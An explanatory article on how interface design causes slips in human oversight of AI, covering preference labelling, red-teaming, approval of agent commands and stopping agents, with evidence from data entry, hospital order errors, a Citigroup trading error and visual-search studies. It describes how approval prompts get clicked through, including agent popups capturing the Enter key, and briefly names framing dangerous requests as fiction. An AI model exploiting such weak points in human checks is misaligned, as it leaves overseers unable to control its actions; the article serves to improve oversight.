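# Interface design and slips in human oversight of AI

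## What is a slip, and where do people judge AI systems?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to train and test AI systems and to control them while they run. Much of this work consists of small judgments. For example, a person might mark the better of two chatbot answers, or allow or refuse a command that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself) proposes to run. People enter each judgment through an interface, such as a button, key, rating scale or text box. They can reach the right verdict but press the wrong key, in which case the AI system receives the wrong verdict.

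Psychologists call this sort of error a slip, which *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines as performing an action that the person did not intend. Donald Norman, a psychologist then at the University of California, San Diego, went through roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and others from sources such as reports of pilot error. He excluded bad goals and bad decisions, so someone who perfectly carries out a wrong decision has not slipped.

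In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the British psychologist James Reason (2008) draws the same distinction by asking first whether the person intended to act at all, and then whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip (the execution went wrong) or a lapse (memory failed). If they did but still missed the goal, the error is probably a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was faulty. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need less, has made a mistake.

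### One reviewer, two answers

For example, a reviewer whose job is to compare chatbot answers might see two replies to a user who asked whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these tablets less effective, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B says the combination is fine. The reviewer presses 1 to choose A or 2 to choose B.

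She reads both, prefers A, and presses 2. This is a slip.

Or she picks A correctly and means to flag B as dangerous, but a colleague interrupts and she submits the item without the flag. This is a memory lapse. Norman counts forgotten intentions as slips, while Reason names them separately. The distinction makes little difference to people using the data, because either way the record doesn't match what she meant.

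If she believes B, perhaps because it sounds confident, and presses 2 on purpose, she has made a mistake. Reason distinguishes between kinds of mistake. She may have applied a normally sound rule where it does not fit, such as "prefer the answer that gets to the point", or she may not know enough pharmacology to judge.

Now suppose the question at the top of the screen has changed for this batch from "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer is more harmful?", and she hasn't noticed. She presses 1 to mark A as the better answer, as she has all morning, and the tool records A as the more harmful answer. This is a mode error, which means she acted as if the system were in a different state from the one it was in.

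Mode errors fit the scheme a little awkwardly. Norman puts them among errors in forming the intention because the person has misread the situation, which sounds rather like a mistake. But the reviewer misread the tool. She judged the two answers correctly, and more medical training would not have prevented the wrong label. For oversight, it seems more useful to distinguish misreading the tool from misjudging the answers.

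### How interfaces provoke slips

In Norman's account, skilled people do not supervise their movements step by step. An intention activates a schema, a stored unit of know-how, which activates lower-level schemas for the parts of the task. Each of those runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough, and slips arise because the match need not be exact. Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along a road that is nearly the same as the road home. If the schema for the turn-off is not active enough at the critical moment, the driver goes home instead.

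Several kinds of slip follow, and three of them matter most for screens and keyboards.

In a description error, a person specifies an action too loosely, so it fits more than one object. In one of Norman's cases, a person put the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening. A reviewer can make the same error when two identical buttons are side by side, one under each answer, because "press the button under the good one" is nearly the same instruction for both.

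A capture error happens when a habit takes over. Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." If A has been the better answer thirty times in a row, reading, pressing 1 and moving on has become a habit, and on the thirty-first item the reviewer may prefer B and press 1 anyway. Reason calls these slips strong habit intrusions and estimates that they make up about 40% of absent-minded slips. That figure deserves some caution, because Norman declined to give percentages for his own collection, reasoning that observers are selective about what they write down. Such slips can have grave results. Reason describes a bus driver in Wales who in 1982 took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died.

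Mode errors got their name from early text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. Norman mentions an experimental editor in which typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then made the damage impossible to undo.

*Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarizes Norman's later advice, which gives a different fix for each of the three kinds of slip: better feedback about the state of the system for mode errors, a better arrangement of the system for description errors, and command sequences that do not overlap for capture errors.

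Experience protects people from slips less than one might expect. Reason finds that absent-minded slips are most likely when a person's attention is elsewhere during a routine, well-practised task in familiar surroundings. He calls them the penalty for being skilled. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010) note in *Reducing number entry errors* that people typing numbers into machines look at the display less as they become more skilled. An experienced reviewer making her two-hundredth comparison of the day fits both descriptions, but how often she slips would have to be measured.

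It also matters whether the reviewer notices her slip. People catch many slips as they make them, but Norman argues that they can do so only if they get feedback at the level where the error occurred. He describes a van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The driver repeated the request through several rounds of confusion, apparently checking the pronunciation of the word but not whether it was the right word. A labelling tool that just moves on to the next item gives similarly unhelpful feedback, because it shows the reviewer that her keypress worked but not which answer it chose.

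### Four jobs

Human judgments enter AI oversight mainly through four jobs, and the consequences of a wrong keypress differ a good deal between them.

The ibuprofen reviewer is doing preference labelling. She sees a prompt, or a whole conversation, with two candidate answers, and records which is better. She may do this with a single click or by choosing a point on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie option. The eight-point scale was used in early work at the AI company Anthropic. Ordinary users sometimes do the same job unpaid, when ChatGPT shows them two replies to choose between.

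Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First they train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect preference labels and use them to train a separate reward model, which scores answers to prompts, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. People don't read most of these new answers, so an error the reward model learned from reviewers' labels can affect far more text than the reviewers saw. Developers now get many of their labels from AI models instead of people, but Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

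The effect of a slip depends partly on the set-up. Developers typically reduce the eight-point scale to a plain "A" or "B" before training the reward model, so pressing 2 instead of 1 changes nothing. Pressing 5 instead of 4 changes the recorded choice from A to B, but only for a reviewer who barely preferred A. With two plain buttons, a slip reverses a strong preference as easily as a weak one. Where reviewers label every turn of a conversation, the conversation usually continues from the chosen answer, so a reviewer who slips finds the next turn built on the answer she meant to reject and may notice her mistake that way. Lambert describes the design of these interfaces as more art than science, because researchers have done little to measure how small changes in them affect people.

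Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make an AI system fail. The red-teamer typically sees a chat window or a text box and types whatever might work, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. They then read the reply and mark whether it counts as a failure. Developers use the failures to fix the system, and they may use the share of successful attempts to measure its safety. If a red-teamer gets the chatbot to recommend a dangerous drug combination but clicks "safe" by mistake, developers lose an example they could have used for a fix, and any safety measure based on the results omits a real failure. In red-teaming, interface friction, the time and effort a tool requires beyond the judgment itself, reduces the number of attempts people make, so some failures are never found.

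Approving an agent's actions is a more recent job, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a typical case. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode the agent stops for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The person sees the proposed action and a short list of options, chooses one with the arrow keys and presses Enter. Some options, such as "don't ask again", cover more than the action shown. The response takes effect at once, so a wrongly approved command runs, whereas in preference labelling thousands of other labels may dilute a wrong one.

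Two reports about the AI code editor Cursor describe users approving an agent's action by accident. *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, a bug report on an August 2025 build, describes a user who was typing a message while the agent worked. The agent's request to check out files popped up just as the user went to press Enter. The keypress accepted the request, and the user's workspace files were gone. *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*, a report on a later version, describes a user who pressed Enter in a search box and approved an agent's action instead. These mode errors are particularly unfair because the mode changed when the user was already about to press the key. Both reports are individual complaints, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

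The fourth job is instructing or stopping an agent. The person sees a running transcript of the agent's work and types instructions in ordinary language or uses a control key. The agent acts on the response directly. In Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels the current work and pressing Escape twice rewinds the code or the conversation to an earlier point, according to Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts*. Shift+Tab changes how much the agent may do without asking. Anthropic says repeated presses cycle from the default mode to one that accepts edits and then to a planning mode, and the status bar names the active mode. Someone who wants the planning mode but presses once instead of twice lets the agent make edits without asking. Anthropic also describes an auto mode, in which classifier models take over the approvals. A single choice of mode can then replace many separate decisions, so a slip in that choice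 affects more of what the agent does.

The same Shift+Tab combination caused a worse problem inside permission prompts, where a user can open a comment field. According to Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates*, pressing Shift+Tab in that field should have closed it, but instead it approved the edit and granted permission for further edits for the whole session. Anthropic fixed the bug in August 2026. Ishikawa tested the repaired version and notes that people might press this key without thinking, just to leave the field.

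### What the log leaves out

All four jobs record the response and usually little else. For the ibuprofen question, the record might be "B". That entry could come from a reviewer who slipped, one who believed answer B, or one who had stopped reading and was pressing keys to get through the batch. Reason and others would call the last case a violation because it is deliberate.

Thimbleby and Cairns illustrate the same ambiguity with a spreadsheet. If someone types "3.1." with an extra point at the end, Excel treats the entry as text and leaves it out of the total without a warning. The cell looks the same whether the person hit the key twice by accident, thought a final point was harmless, or wanted to hide a figure.

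Sometimes the record does not show what the person pressed. Thimbleby and Cairns discuss a patient who died the day after an infusion pump had been running at 68 millilitres an hour instead of 6.8. The official explanation was that the nurse had programmed the pump incorrectly. But many medical devices log the resulting number rather than the keys pressed, so the nurse could conceivably have pressed the decimal point. Claude Code had a similar but milder fault until the August 2026 update: if a user pressed an arrow key and then Enter in quick succession, the program selected the option that had been highlighted before the arrow key was pressed. A log of the selected option would suggest a user error where there was none.

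Slips in preference labels are also hard to identify, because there is often no correct answer to check the labels against. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be poor. A label that conflicts with the other reviewers' labels could be a slip, a mistake or a sincere difference of taste.

Because of this uncertainty, a developer may choose the wrong fix for bad labels. Longer guidelines address mistakes, but if the reviewers were slipping, they will do very little and an undo key might help much more.

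To get around this problem, Norman analysed only those slips in his collection that the person or an observer had written down straight away, where possible with a note of what the person had been thinking. Oversight data rarely includes such notes, so a study needs another way to tell slips from mistakes. Researchers can include items so easy that hardly anyone could misjudge them, so that a wrong response is probably a slip. Seeded items of ordinary difficulty (cases with known answers, placed among the real ones) are less informative because they show that the reviewer was wrong but not why. Researchers can also show people their response and let them change it. Someone who slipped will often correct it on sight, while someone who made a mistake still believes the answer and will tend to leave it alone, though some people change a response because they have reconsidered their judgement.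 In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason warns that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can remain a matter of debate even after someone has found them, so any count based on the errors people notice in their own work will probably include too few mistakes.

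## How often do people slip, and what changes the rate?

Industries in which pressing the wrong button can kill someone have been estimating human error rates for decades, a practice their engineers call human reliability analysis. One of its best-known methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s.

An analyst using HEART first chooses the generic task that best fits the job. Each generic task has a base error probability. For a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill, it is 0.02, or one error in fifty attempts. For a familiar, well-designed task that a motivated expert performs with time to correct errors, it is 0.0004. The analyst then goes through a list of conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. Too little time to detect and correct errors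 multiplies the probability by up to 11, an override that is too easy to reach by up to 9, and the lack of any obvious way to reverse an unintended action by up to 8. Few jobs are as bad as they could be, so the analyst also decides what proportion of each condition applies, from 0 to 1. With a base probability B, multipliers m and proportions p, the estimate is

B × [(m₁ − 1)p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)p₂ + 1] × …

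For the reviewer comparing answers about ibuprofen, the base error probability might be 0.02. Slight time pressure, with a weight p of 0.1, doubles it. Her tool also has no undo key. An analyst who counts that condition in full multiplies by 8 and gets 0.32, while one who gives it a weight of 0.25 multiplies by 2.75 and gets 0.11. Either way, more than one label in ten would be wrong, which seems far too many for a choice between two keys. If both conditions applied in full, the formula would give 1.76, which is too high to be a probability.

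The evidence for these numbers is thin. Williams took the multipliers from the experimental literature but did not publish the full data behind them, so outsiders can't check where the 8 came from. The formula also assumes that each condition multiplies the risk independently of the others. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two rival methods on thirty tasks with known error rates, and about 72% of the estimates came within a factor of ten of the true rate. By that standard, an estimate of 10% for a job with a true rate of 1% counts as a success. HEART also doesn't separate slips from mistakes. Its list of conditions is a decent checklist for a designer, but fields where researchers have counted slips are a better source for how often people make them.

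### Copying what is on the page

Data entry gives fairly clean figures on slips, because the typist only has to copy the right answer from a sheet of paper. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 of how data get into medical research databases. When one person typed the data once, an average of 0.29% of fields were wrong, or about one in 345. When people entered the data twice and resolved the differences, the figure was 0.14%. Error rates in single-entry studies ranged widely, from 0.04% to 6.5%, and different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

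The same review gives an error rate of 6.57% for the harder job of reading a patient's medical record and deciding what belongs in each field. This is more than twenty times the rate for typing. People doing this work presumably hit wrong keys about as often as typists do, so most of the extra errors must come from finding and interpreting the information. The ratio is rough because the two rates come from different studies of different people. Still, comparing two chatbot answers seems more like reading a medical record than copying a form, so mistakes probably outnumber slips in that task too.

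Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to type 30 data sheets once, to type them once and check the entries by eye, or to type them twice. Checking by eye left about thirty times as many errors as typing twice, and it was not significantly better than not checking. Because of these errors, two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently the items of a questionnaire measure the same thing. Some values were off by more than 0.4.

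One likely explanation is that people who check their own entries already believe they are right and see what they expect to see. With double entry, software can find every place where the two versions differ, so finding these differences doesn't depend on a person noticing them.

In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again the most accurate method. But whenever participants using it left an error behind, they had cleared the mismatch warning by making the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet, and sometimes they introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person.

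The design of the keys also matters. *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compared two ways of setting a number on an infusion pump, a numeric keypad and an interface with only up and down keys, which raise or lower the displayed number. Participants entered the same 100 numbers on simulations of both, clicking the keys with a mouse while an eye tracker followed their gaze. On four of the entries, the software registered a single press twice to imitate a faulty key.

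The 18 participants in the analysis confirmed an average of 3.61 wrong numbers per hundred on the keypad and 1.56 with the up and down keys. Most of that gap comes from the planted faults, since people missed an average of 1.72 out of four on the keypad and 0.28 with the up and down keys. Without these misses, the averages are about 1.9 and 1.3, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. So the up and down keys seem to have helped people mainly by making errors easier to notice.

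The eye-tracking data suggest why. With the keypad, participants looked at the keys for 271 seconds and at the display for 26 seconds. With the up and down keys, they looked at the display for 553 seconds, because they had to watch the number change to know when to stop. The display also showed the number when they used the keypad, but they didn't need to look at it. This fits Norman's point that people catch a slip only if they get feedback at the right level.

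The up and down keys were safer but much slower than the keypad, taking 8.2 seconds per number against 1.65, and Oladimeji and colleagues acknowledge that the slowness alone might account for some of the accuracy. Wrong numbers were off by an average of 71 with the keypad and less than 1 with the up and down keys, largely because people left out the decimal point 28 times on the keypad and never with the other design. One participant made a slip specific to the up and down keys, entering numbers such as 7.04 instead of 7.4 seventeen times, possibly because the display always showed two decimal places and 7.4 appeared as 7.40.

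### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals provide the best evidence on slips in real work. Doctors ordering drugs and tests on a computer sometimes enter an order that is right for one patient in another patient's record. This is usually a slip, because the doctor has judged the case correctly. It may be a misclick on the next name in a list, or a mode error in which the doctor thinks a different record is open. Misclicks seem to be the less common of the two. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, report a study that attributed only 10% of wrong-patient orders to confusing neighbouring items on the screen.

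Hospitals used to count wrong-patient orders from staff reports, which suggested about nine a year in an average hospital. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched computer logs instead. Their method, called retract-and-reorder, finds cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. To check whether these cases were errors, researchers phoned the clinicians shortly afterwards, and the clinicians confirmed 170 of 223 (76%).

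This method gives about 5,246 wrong-patient orders at the four hospitals in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which describes the group's work, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. The rate per order is low, but one clinician in six placed an order for the wrong patient during the year.

The method identifies slips by the corrections that follow them, which avoids much of the ambiguity of ordinary records but misses every slip that nobody corrected in time. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe the events it captures as near misses that clinicians caught before they reached the patient. The true slip rate (the share of responses that differ from what the person meant to give) must therefore be higher than the genuine cases alone indicate, and the logs do not show by how much.

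Spector and colleagues also want to use the logs to find other errors, such as wrong doses. In one health system, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in 2018 and cancelled 1.8% of them within half an hour. They re-entered about 11,500 of the cancelled orders for a different patient, and nearly ten times as many for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose or frequency. The same-patient cases are harder to interpret, because the log looks the same whether a doctor mistyped a dose or reconsidered it. Interviews with the clinicians can help determine which happened.

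### A click compared with re-entry

Adelman and colleagues used the logs to run a randomized trial of two safeguards, with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. Some clinicians saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm that this was the right patient. Others had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen. A control group saw neither safeguard.

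The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% CI 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (95% CI 29% to 50%). Both gave clinicians a chance to notice they had the wrong patient, but only re-entry made it hard to continue without thinking about who the patient was.

Retract-and-reorder counts only the errors that people catch, so the count would also fall if a safeguard made clinicians overconfident and less likely to look again after ordering. This seems unlikely to explain a 40% reduction, but the logs alone can't rule it out.

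Re-entry can also become routine. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a hospital where clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth into a box that covered about three quarters of the screen but left the open record's banner visible behind it. A clinician in the wrong record could pass the check by copying the details from that banner, without confirming that the record belonged to the intended patient. The students who made their two data entries match each other did something similar.

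The extra time is small on each occasion but adds up. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session in the 2013 trial. In the hospital with the visible banner, it added between 4 and 6.2 seconds. Five New York emergency departments used a simpler safeguard, a box that asked clinicians to confirm the patient's identity and that they could not close for 2.5 seconds. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at once and were still 25% below the old level two years later. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 2.0 per 1,000 orders before the change and 1.4 after it, and reports that each error averted took an hour and a half of doctors' time. Clinicians looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average, so it interrupted them about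 1,300 times for each error it prevented.

That 30% is nearly twice the effect of the plain click in the randomized trial. The enforced pause may explain the difference, because it stops people from dismissing the box in one movement. But the New York study compared periods and departments instead of randomizing clinicians, and emergency departments have unusually high error rates, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

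Another plausible safeguard is to let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Safety guidance in the United States had recommended this limit on the theory that having several records open leads to mix-ups. Adelman's group tested it in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), a randomized trial with 3,356 clinicians and more than 12 million orders, and found no significant benefit. Clinicians limited to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, compared with 88.0 for those who could open up to four.

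An obvious weakness of the trial is that clinicians allowed to open four records still completed 66% of their sessions with only one open, so the restriction changed little for them. In emergency departments, they had a single record open in only 35% of sessions, so the restriction should have made much more difference there, but the rates were similar, at 157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without it. The interval around that comparison includes reductions of up to 17%, but an effect as large as re-entry's looks very unlikely. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, the revised guidance has dropped the recommendation for such limits, which had led clinicians to adopt risky workarounds.

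The kind of work affected the error rate far more than the number of open records did. With the limit on open records in place, hospital wards had 186 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, more than twenty times the rate of 8 in outpatient clinics. A single slip rate for ordering would hide this difference. An outpatient doctor typically sees one patient at a time, who is in the room, while a ward doctor moves between many.

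Some changes reduced errors without asking clinicians to do anything extra. Many hospitals used to register newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson", which gave neonatal units lists of nearly identical names. Columbia University describes a 50-bed unit that added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", and the odds of a near-miss order fell by 36%. In Norman's terms, this makes description errors less likely, because "the Jackson girl" now fits fewer entries on the list.

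Photographs also seem to help. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.6 million orders, links a photo at the top of the record to fewer wrong-patient orders. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of these events when the record had a photo, in a children's hospital system. That matches the effect of re-entry without taking extra time. But neither study assigned photos at random, and patients with a photo on file may differ from those without one, for instance because their cases are less urgent. The photo studies are therefore weaker evidence than the trials, as is the study of newborns' names, which compared one unit before and after the change.

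### How Citigroup clicked past 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but instead created an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm in 2024 and published detailed accounts of the error. The case shows how a slip can get past several checks in a row.

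The order screen let traders enter the size of an order either as a dollar value, in a field called "Notional", or as a number of units of a share index, in a field called "Quantity". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader typed 58 million into "Quantity". One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the order was more than 7,000 times too large. A tool the trader could otherwise have used to build the order was unavailable that morning.

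The trader did check the result. A field on the screen normally showed the value of the order, calculated by multiplying the quantity by the previous day's index price. But the data feed that supplied the price was down, so the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected, so the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

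Then a warning box appeared with a single list of 711 messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could. Most of the messages concerned individual shares. The one about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the list and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" is the total value of the order.) The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading to the end. The system did not require scrolling down first.

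The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The regulators fault the design of the warnings. The PRA says that traders could click through them "with ease", and the FCA criticizes the system for putting every kind of warning into one list. Poor design explains well why the trader clicked through the first box, but it is a less convincing explanation for the final confirmation, which clearly displayed an absurd number. By then the trader had checked the size of the order and found the expected figure, and probably saw the last box as a formality. Neither notice includes the trader's explanation, so this is a guess, but it fits the students who checked their own typing and found nothing wrong.

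An algorithm began to sell the shares in small portions, and other automatic controls suspended much of the order. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes. Two monitoring teams failed to alert the trader, who discovered the error only after noticing a strange figure in a separate risk system. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after sending it. The firm lost $48 million, and the two fines came to about £62 million.

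Both regulators say that a hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the London desk introduced one, at $4 billion, eleven days after the error. A hard limit works even if nobody is paying attention, but it blocks only extremely large orders. If the trader had typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the order would have been below the $4 billion limit and gone through.

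Re-entry could have caught both errors. The trader knew the intended value of the order, but none of the boxes asked for it. If the final box had hidden the total and asked the trader to type the value, the trader would presumably have typed something close to 58 million, and the software could have compared this with the $196 billion it had calculated.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The most effective friction made people retype the information that mattered, as in double entry and re-entry, or watch it change, as with the up and down keys. Asking people only to look again or agree had much weaker effects, although an enforced pause may strengthen them. Limiting clinicians to one open record restricted their work without making it clearer which patient they were ordering for.

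This pattern probably applies to AI oversight, because it depends on how people handle routine checks, not on anything specific to medicine or trading. A box reading "Are you sure you prefer A?" resembles the confirmation click, as does a permission prompt that a person can dismiss with Enter. Having the reviewer type a few words about the better answer, such as "warns about blood pressure", would be closer to re-entry, because software or a colleague could check that the note matches the button they pressed. That would take several seconds per label, and reviewers might learn to write notes that fit any answer.

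The numbers themselves are harder to transfer. A preference label needs one keypress while a typed field may need several, so slips should be rarer than the 0.29% error rate per field in single data entry. But a typist can recheck the right answer on paper, while a reviewer has to remember which side the better answer was on, and that side may change from one item to the next. Participants who set numbers on simulated pumps made between 1 and 2 uncorrected errors per hundred, excluding the planted faults, though they were working as fast as they could on unfamiliar devices. This evidence is consistent with a slip rate between one in a thousand and one in fifty for a two-button comparison. The differences between hospital departments suggest large variation even within that range.

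The wrong-patient rate of 58 per 100,000 is lower, but it gives little reason to expect few slips in labeling, because it counts only errors that someone noticed and corrected within minutes. Doctors may notice a missing order when they return to the patient, and a nurse or pharmacist may question an order that makes no sense, but a reviewer usually never sees a label again after submitting it.

Developers could measure some slips directly by adapting the retract-and-reorder method. If a person approves an agent's command, interrupts it within seconds and then refuses the same command, the approval may well have been a slip, and the log already contains the whole sequence. Briefly interviewing the person, as researchers did with clinicians by phone, would show how often that guess is right. Preference-labelling tools would first need to let reviewers change an answer, as correction keys do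 in some visual-search experiments, because otherwise the tools can't record the slips that reviewers notice.

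## Do reviewers miss rare problems by not seeing them or by pressing the wrong key?

Most chatbot answers and most commands that agents propose are harmless, so people who check them spend much of their time looking for something that is rarely there. Psychologists study a simpler version of this job called visual search, in which a person looks at a display of objects and presses one key if a target is present and another if it is absent. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used displays a little like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

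This low-prevalence effect also occurs outside the laboratory. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of research by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

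Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that people who keep answering "absent" correctly start to give up sooner, so they stop searching before they see the target. But ninety-nine "absent" answers in a row also build a habit, and a person might see the target and press the usual key anyway, which Norman would call a capture error. A more thorough search would help when people miss the target, and an undo key would help when they see it but press the wrong key.

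### A key for taking back the last answer

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a simple way to tell the two kinds of error apart. They asked twenty young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among blurred grey pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Each person searched 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. A tool appeared in half of the displays in one block of 200, 10% of another block of 200, and 2% of a block of 1,000. After each keypress the display vanished, and the next one appeared half a second later. Ten people could press Escape during the next display to reverse their previous answer, but no one was told whether their answers were right.

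People got no feedback and could no longer see the old display, so they could correct a miss only if they had noticed the tool. The number of corrections is therefore a rough count of how often people saw the tool but pressed the wrong key, and the remaining misses are mostly cases where they didn't see it.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no Escape key | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
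|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, people with and without the Escape key missed about the same share of tools, so the key does not seem to have made people careless. Those with the key used it to correct half of their misses when tools were common and nearly two thirds when tools were rare. Misses accounted for 94.4% of all corrections. People without the key also seemed to know about some of their misses, because they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the display after a missed rare tool than on the display before it.

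In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting people correct themselves seems to have removed about two thirds of the rise in misses when tools were rare. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%. That rise was not statistically significant, but with ten people and only 20 rare tools each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves therefore goes further than their data.

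When tools were rare, people with the Escape key took back a wrong "absent" on about 17% of the displays that had a tool, while people without the key wrongly pressed "present" on only 0.06% of the displays that had none. The computer model of visual search in *Covert-attention shifting superseded* would not produce this imbalance, because it treats slips as a fixed chance of pressing the opposite key, whichever answer was intended. The slips look more like capture errors, in which people press the key they are used to pressing. A reviewer's slip rate could therefore be tiny for harmless outputs and large for harmful ones.

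Some of the corrections may fix hasty judgments rather than slips. A person might decide on "absent", press the intended key, and recognise the hammer a moment later from a lingering impression of the display. Fleck and Mitroff leave open how much of the effect comes from such late recognition and how much from failing to hold back the habitual key, but an undo key helps in both cases.

Slowing people down does not seem to help much. Wolfe's group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and they still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have waited before starting to search, or that watching their own speed distracted them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list an enforced delay among several remedies that failed to eliminate the effect.

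### When people have nothing to correct

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They let people correct their answers but used realistic images of luggage, and the low-prevalence effect remained. In an X-ray of a packed bag, objects overlap and a knife may lie at an odd angle, so people can fail to recognise it and not know that their answer needs correcting.

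Eye-tracking studies also find failures of perception. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) combined eye tracking with a task that shows pictures in rapid succession, to test whether people miss rare targets for reasons other than early quitting or wrong keypresses. Summarizing this research in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) write that people often never look at the rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one.

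Dewis and colleagues propose mind-wandering as a further cause. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the displays, whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and once the analysis took this into account, rarity explained little. But a distracted person can overlook a target or press the wrong key out of habit, so this result fits both explanations. Some people may also have blamed wandering thoughts because they knew they had made an error. Dewis and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving no feedback, but Fleck and Mitroff's participants often knew about their errors without any.

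The standard statistical analysis can't separate the explanations either. Signal detection theory describes a person's answers with two numbers. Let H be the share of targets the person reports and F the share of empty displays on which the person wrongly reports one. The function z converts each share into units on a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

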